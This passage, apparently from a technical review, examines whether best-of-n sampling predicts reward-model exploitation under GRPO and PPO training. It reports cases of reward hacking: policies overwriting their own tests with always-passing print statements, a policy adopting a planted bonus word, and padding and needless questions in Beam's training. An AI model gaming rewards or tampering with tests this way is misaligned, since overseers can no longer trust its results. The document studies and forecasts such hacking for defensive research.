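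Training on ranks ignores the size of the gaps between scores. In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) replace GRPO's advantages with evenly spaced values from 2 for the highest-scoring answer to −2 for the lowest. They argue that because reward models learn from comparisons, their rankings are more reliable than their score differences. On summarization and chat tasks with Qwen3 policies of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, GOPO reached higher proxy scores than GRPO, and a language model judge preferred its answers at most stages of training.

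Part of GOPO's lead over GRPO may come from larger updates. For groups of eight, its average squared advantage is 1.7 times GRPO's, which has much the same effect as a higher learning rate, and its policy's KL also rose faster. Still, the two methods produced different policies from the same reward model, and no best-of-n test of that reward model could have predicted the difference.

In principle, best-of-n results should predict the outcome of rank-based training better than that of PPO, with GRPO somewhere in between. But the ranks come from the current policy's answers, so the predictions would still get worse as training moved the policy away from the base model.

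### No direct test for GRPO

No published study appears to have measured best-of-n divergence for a set of reward models and then checked whether it predicts how they perform under GRPO. The evidence from Kim and colleagues and from RewardBench 2 concerns PPO, and the arguments about normalization only suggest how GRPO might differ.

The nearest comparison is again by Wang and colleagues, who applied best-of-n and RLOO to the same small policies and reward models. RLOO resembles GRPO but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They measured the share of the proxy gain that the gold reward did not match,

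$$1 - \frac{\text{gain in gold score}}{\text{gain in proxy score}},$$

with both scores standardized. After 600 steps of RLOO, this share was 41% and 43% for a Qwen policy trained against two different reward models, and 61% and 66% for a Llama policy trained against the same two.

Best-of-64 showed no such difference between policies. When the team compared reward models trained on equal amounts of data, the averages for three policy families were within 7 points of one another. This suggests that best-of-n can miss differences in exploitability, though the RLOO policies may have moved much further than best-of-64 could. The study can't show whether best-of-n *ranks* reward models correctly, because the team trained each policy against only two, and their results were 2 and 5 points apart. The team compared the two methods at an equal KL of 4 nats only to see whether a reward model from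 the policy's own family is easier to exploit, and found no sign of that under either method.

Studies of exploitation under GRPO usually don't include a best-of-n test on the same reward model. Tiwari and colleagues, whose GRPO runs reached near-perfect scores with almost no correct answers, also reworded the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average reward had risen from 0.246 to 0.641 during training, and rewording reduced it to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain came from style. Their results don't show whether the base policy's highest-scoring answers already had that style.

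In one GRPO experiment, best-of-n has the same success rate under two different rewards. Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to satisfy two constraints in each answer, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave half a point per constraint, and the other gave one point only if the answer satisfied both. Under either reward, best-of-n returns a fully correct answer whenever the n samples include one.

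GRPO could produce very different results with the two rewards. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the policy sometimes learned only that one with partial credit, but learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. In other cases with a similar imbalance, the policy learned both quickly with partial credit, and training with the all-or-nothing reward failed.

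## Exploits that best-of-n is unlikely to find

Even if best-of-n and reinforcement learning used a reward model's scores in the same way, they would apply them to different answers. Best-of-n draws every answer from the base policy and can make an answer at most n times as probable as it was under that policy. An answer with a probability of one in a million therefore stays at or below about one in a thousand at n = 1,024, however highly the reward model scores it. Reinforcement learning draws each batch from a policy that earlier updates have changed, so increases in an answer's probability compound. An exploit that becomes 20% more probable with every update goes from one in a million to about one in two in 72 updates.

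The size of the possible damage depends on a quantity that Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, call coverage. It is the average, over the optimized policy's answers, of how many times more probable each answer has become:

$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right].$$

If ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the base policy's answers, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its average error on the optimized policy's answers to $\sqrt{C(\pi)\,\varepsilon^2}$, where C(π) is the optimized policy's coverage. For best-of-n, C is at most n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2. Suppose the reward model is exact except for one answer, which it overrates by 1 point and which the base policy gives with a probability of one in a million. Then ε² is also one in a million, and the average error on the answers that best-of-1,024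 selects can't exceed 0.023. A policy that always gives the overrated answer has a coverage of a million and an average error of 1.

### Rare exploits

In a pool the size of Kim and colleagues', with 1,024 answers to each of about 500 problems, an exploit with a base probability of one in a million has about a 40% chance of appearing at all (1 − e^(−0.512)). If it appears, it will usually be selected for only one problem. With correctness as the gold reward, that changes the average gold score by at most 1/500, or 0.2 percentage points, which is far less than the noise in the curve. To be selected for 5% of the problems at n = 1,024, an exploit needs a base probability of about one in 20,000.

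Reinforcement learning might also miss an exploit that best-of-n misses. Kim and colleagues' PPO runs needed only about 60,000 answers each, so a one-in-a-million exploit had a 6% chance of turning up in a given run, unless training had first made it more probable. PPO can't reinforce an answer that the policy never gives. If no series of small, rewarded changes leads to the exploit, both the best-of-n test and the training run may well miss it.

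Some errors are so improbable that ordinary sampling would not find them. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used an adversarial search to find token sequences that score highly on Starling 7B-alpha, a public reward model. The best one scored 2.24, while answers from a Llama chat model averaged 0.33. But its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that gave this sequence as 1% of its answers would have more than 13 nats of KL divergence from the chat model, and its average score would rise by only about 0.02.

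Whether best-of-n finds an exploit depends as much on the policy as on the reward model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty automatic checkers, concludes that a policy can't use an exploit if it is too weak to produce the trigger. In one of the studies it covers, Llama-3.1-8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers primed it to hack, while Qwen models of similar size did not.

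Reinforcement learning can also find rare exploits because it samples more answers than a best-of-n test. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training Beam, an open-weight language model with 501 billion parameters, on more than 100 million sampled answers. A one-in-a-million behaviour would appear about 100 times in that many answers, even if training never made it more common. A best-of-n test of the usual size draws about 200 times fewer answers.

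### Exploits that training reaches gradually

The more worrying exploits are those that reinforcement learning can reach through small steps that each raise the reward. Suppose the lengths of a base policy's answers follow a bell curve with an average of 200 words and a standard deviation of 50, and the reward model gives longer answers higher scores. The best of 1,024 draws will average about 360 words, or 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. If extra length is useful up to 500 words and is padding after that, the gold score will only rise during the test. For the best draw to average 500 words, which is 6 standard deviations above the mean, best-of-n would need several hundred million draws per prompt.

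Training can get there gradually. If every update makes the average answer 5 words longer, 60 updates are enough.

Shifting the average by k standard deviations without changing the spread produces a KL divergence of k²/2 nats, so a shift of six standard deviations produces 18 nats. If the average moves at a steady pace, the KL grows with the square of the number of updates, as it did in Gao and colleagues' PPO runs without a KL penalty. Best-of-1,024 has a KL of 5.9 nats. A shift with the same KL would move the average 3.4 standard deviations, only slightly further than best-of-1,024 does. Training moves the average further mainly because it can reach a higher KL.

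A KL penalty stops this drift only if it is large relative to the reward for the trait. If the reward model adds r points per standard deviation of length, and β is the penalty coefficient, the optimum is r/β standard deviations from the starting point. With β = 0.05 and r = 0.25, that is 5 standard deviations.

Best-of-n can miss a fault for similar reasons when the mistakes have nothing to do with length. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers a reward model that scores correct answers Δ points higher than wrong ones on average, while the wrong answers' scores have the larger standard deviation, by s points. With bell-curve scores, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

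$$n^{\star} = e^{\Delta^2/(2s^2)}.$$

If the means are 1 apart and the standard deviations differ by 0.3, n* is about 260, which a test can reach. If the standard deviations differ by 0.2, n* is about 268,000, more samples than any routine test draws. But the KL divergence at that n is only 11.5 nats, close to the roughly 10 nats that OpenAI's researchers reported for reinforcement learning.

### When the test raises a false alarm

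Best-of-n can also make a reward model look worse than it would prove in training. It returns only the highest-scoring answer, so one severely overscored answer is enough to spoil the result for a prompt. Suppose one answer in 500 gets a very high score by mistake, for reasons specific to its prompt. Best-of-1,024 would return such an answer on 87% of prompts, while a GRPO group of eight answers would contain one only 1.6% of the time. Reinforcing that answer would teach the policy little about other prompts, and a run that uses each prompt once would not encounter the same prompt again.

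Gui and colleagues found that when errors are heavy-tailed, best-of-n falls back to the quality of a random answer. Kwa and colleagues studied a similar process that keeps every answer above a rising threshold. They found the same result when the tail of true quality is sufficiently lighter than the tail of the error.

Heavy tails can still do harm in training. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed reward there is always a policy with an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. For example, suppose the share of the base policy's answers scoring above t is 1/t³ for t above 1. A policy that gives an answer scoring above 1,000 once in every thousand replies raises the average score by about 1.5 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats. If scores were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, that gain would require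 at least 1.5 nats. In the heavy-tailed case, a KL penalty would barely discourage the policy, even though nearly all its extra score might be error.

The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but training still has to find it. In the example, the base policy gives an answer scoring above 1,000 once in a billion draws. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that quality may well improve. The danger is greater when the rare high-scoring answers share something the policy can learn, such as a phrase or a layout, because finding one makes the others easier to find. In that case best-of-n's warning would be correct. GRPO's normalization limits how much a single extreme score can change the policy, whereas PPO has no such limit unless the developer clips or rescales the rewards.

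It is unclear how often heavy tails cause false alarms in practice. Starling's scores on 16,000 answers from the Llama chat model looked approximately normal, as did a smaller reward model's scores on random text. Starling's scores on 30,000 random token sequences were ambiguous. These samples provide little evidence about errors rarer than one in ten thousand. Overoptimization can also occur with light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues suspect that Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization because reward-model errors depend on the quality of the answer, which can make the gold curve fall even when the errors are normally distributed.

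Training can raise accuracy even when the reward gives best-of-n no useful signal. With random rewards, best-of-n returns a random answer, so its gold curve is flat. Yet *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause. One proposal is that clipping strengthened the model's existing tendency toward code-style reasoning, and another is that the test problems were in its training data. The gains largely vanished on a newer test, and Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

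### Training runs in which an exploit took over

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, planted an exploit on purpose. They used a Skywork reward model and added half a standard deviation to its score whenever an answer contained the word "absolutely". They then trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which wrote out its reasoning before answering. Each step used 64 prompts with eight answers apiece. The table gives the share of answers containing the word:

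| Training step | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

Best-of-n would have given little warning of this exploit, even though about 15 of the first 512 answers from the policy without reasoning would have contained the word. If the bonus is half a standard deviation of the scores on a single prompt, those scores follow a bell curve, and the word is otherwise unrelated to the score, then best-of-1,024 raises the share of answers containing the word from 3% to only about one in eight. The gap between the proxy score and the same score without the bonus would widen by about 0.05 standard deviations. After 100 steps of training, it had widened by about 0.46.

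With the ordinary reward model and no bonus, Bhaskar and colleagues found habits that were less artificial after GRPO. Answers grew by an average of 166 words without reasoning and 170 with it. Closing lines that invite the user to keep chatting became more common, by 18 and 23 percentage points respectively. Some of the extra length may have been useful, but length is the kind of trait that training can increase a little at every step.

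An exploit can also change form during training. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models with GRPO on programming problems and let them overwrite the tests that decided the reward. For about ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but their own programs failed the new checks. They then went back to trying to solve the problems. From about step 25, they rewrote the tests again, this time with print statements that always passed, and this soon became the dominant behaviour. The pattern appeared with all five random seeds for both models.

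Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, without changing the reward. The lower the limit, the sooner the successful exploit returned. A best-of-n test would give the same result at every limit, because the base policy and the scoring method stay the same.

The choice of algorithm can matter in the same way. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes a policy trained with A2C, an older relative of PPO without clipping. Its proxy score rose without a matching rise in win rate, and then its win rate fell from around 50% to zero between about steps 3,400 and 3,800. GRPO was more stable with the same model and showed only mild hacking late in training, but it led to sustained reward hacking in another of the paper's settings.

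The Beam report shows the problem at a much larger scale. To improve Beam's conversation, Reflection used GRPO to train a policy against a generative reward model. This was a language model that compared each answer with a fixed reference answer and gave one of five verdicts. Under the first training recipe, quality peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model. The second recipe used a stronger reward model and better reference answers, and quality plateaued early. The third added fixes for the exploits the team had found, and quality kept rising.

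One of those exploits came from other tasks in the training mix. Reflection had also trained the policy on tasks that required asking a simulated user for missing information, and the policy began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. The team added graders that penalized needless follow-up questions, self-praise, and asking for clarification instead of answering. A best-of-n test on the starting policy could easily have missed this habit, because the other tasks introduced it later.

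Reflection relied on people to catch such changes. Every two weeks, they rated the latest policy versions' answers to 200 to 300 prompts. As the model improved, raters shifted from valuing answers that covered everything the user asked to valuing focused ones. The team used the ratings to recalibrate an automatic judge, which predicted that Beam would beat GLM-5.2, a competing model, 56.5% of the time. Human raters preferred Beam 56.3% of the time. The report gives no best-of-n results for the reward model that failed, so we can't tell whether best-of-n sampling would have caught the first collapse.

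### Forecasting from small training runs

A developer worried about exploits that only training can reach might train on a small scale and extrapolate. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) presents a simulator for this purpose. It predicts the *onset* of reward hacking, which the paper defines as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks.

The researchers used LeetCode programming problems in which they had left a loophole. In the main environment, a model could define the function that tested its own program, and the program earned full reward if it passed either the real tests or the model's own. In another environment, a model could earn full reward by hard-coding the answers to the examples in the prompt. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3 policies with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, in 325 runs covering 33 combinations of settings.

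These runs showed that the initial hacking rate doesn't determine the onset. A policy that hacked more often before training could take much longer to reach 50% than one that hacked less. The same starting policy also reached 50% at very different times depending on the learning rate, prompt order and number of answers per prompt. More answers per prompt could make the onset earlier, probably because the policy discovered a rare hack sooner. Starting with easy problems led to earlier hacking than many other orders. In the hard-coding environment, the most common shortcuts at the start were flawed programs that happened to pass the examples, but the much rarer hard-coded answers eventually took over.

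A pool of answers from the base policy gives the initial hacking rate but contains nothing about these later changes. SimHack starts from such a pool, 1,024 answers per prompt in the main environment, and learns the rest from training runs:

1. For each prompt, estimate how often the starting policy gives a correct answer, a hack or anything else.
2. Simulate a training step by drawing imaginary answers with those probabilities, for the prompts that the planned run would use at that step.
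3. Weight each answer by its reward relative to the others for the same prompt, as GRPO does, and update the probabilities for all prompts.
4. Repeat until the end of the planned run, and simulate the whole run 100 times to get a range of onset times.

The update in the third step has the form

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t) \odot S_t + \beta(B_t),$$

where $S_t$ holds the probabilities for every prompt, $B_t$ is the batch of imaginary answers, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The α term strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and β adds new ones, so a successful hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others. Deng and colleagues fitted both terms to a few real runs. (The working version applies the update to log-odds and smooths it over time.)

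For the main test, they fitted SimHack to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter policy and predicted the median onset for the 4-billion-parameter policy under eight recipes. They checked the predictions against ten real runs of the larger policy with each recipe. SimHack's predictions were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% when five of the real runs were used to predict the other five. SimHack also ranked the recipes better, with a rank correlation of 0.85 against 0.67.

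Both methods had zero error on one of the eight recipes, which had a low learning rate. This is probably because hacking never reached 50%, in which case the team recorded the last step as the onset. Without that recipe, SimHack still has the lower average error, at 12.9% compared with 26.9%.

Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose four orderings of the prompts that it predicted would delay hacking. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orderings, and the policies solved slightly more problems honestly before it began. Best-of-n can't help choose an ordering, because its results don't depend on the order of the prompts.

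The ten small reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, and one run with the larger policy took about 49, so simulation saves compute once a developer compares more than about three training recipes for the same reward. But comparing ten reward models under one recipe would probably require new reference runs for each, about 1,330 GPU-hours in total, whereas training the larger policy once against each reward model would take about 490. A much larger policy would shift the balance toward simulation, because full runs would then take far more compute than small ones.

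Deng and colleagues' environments also differ from the reward models that researchers usually test with best-of-n. Their reward comes from running programs, and the team knew about the loophole and had rules for labelling each answer as a hack or not. A learned reward model may have many faults that nobody has listed, and an answer that is somewhat too long or too flattering does not clearly fit any of SimHack's three categories. The small reference policy may also be too weak to find an exploit that the larger policy can use.

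A developer can also run a short training trial instead of using the simulator. A trial needs no list of known exploits and, unlike best-of-n, includes the feedback that turns a slight preference into a habit. But it may end before an exploit becomes common. In the "absolutely" experiment, the policy without reasoning used the word in 3% of answers both at the start and at step 40, but in 95% at step 100. Repeating a trial also helps less than one might expect, because even five full runs poorly predicted the median of five more under identical settings.
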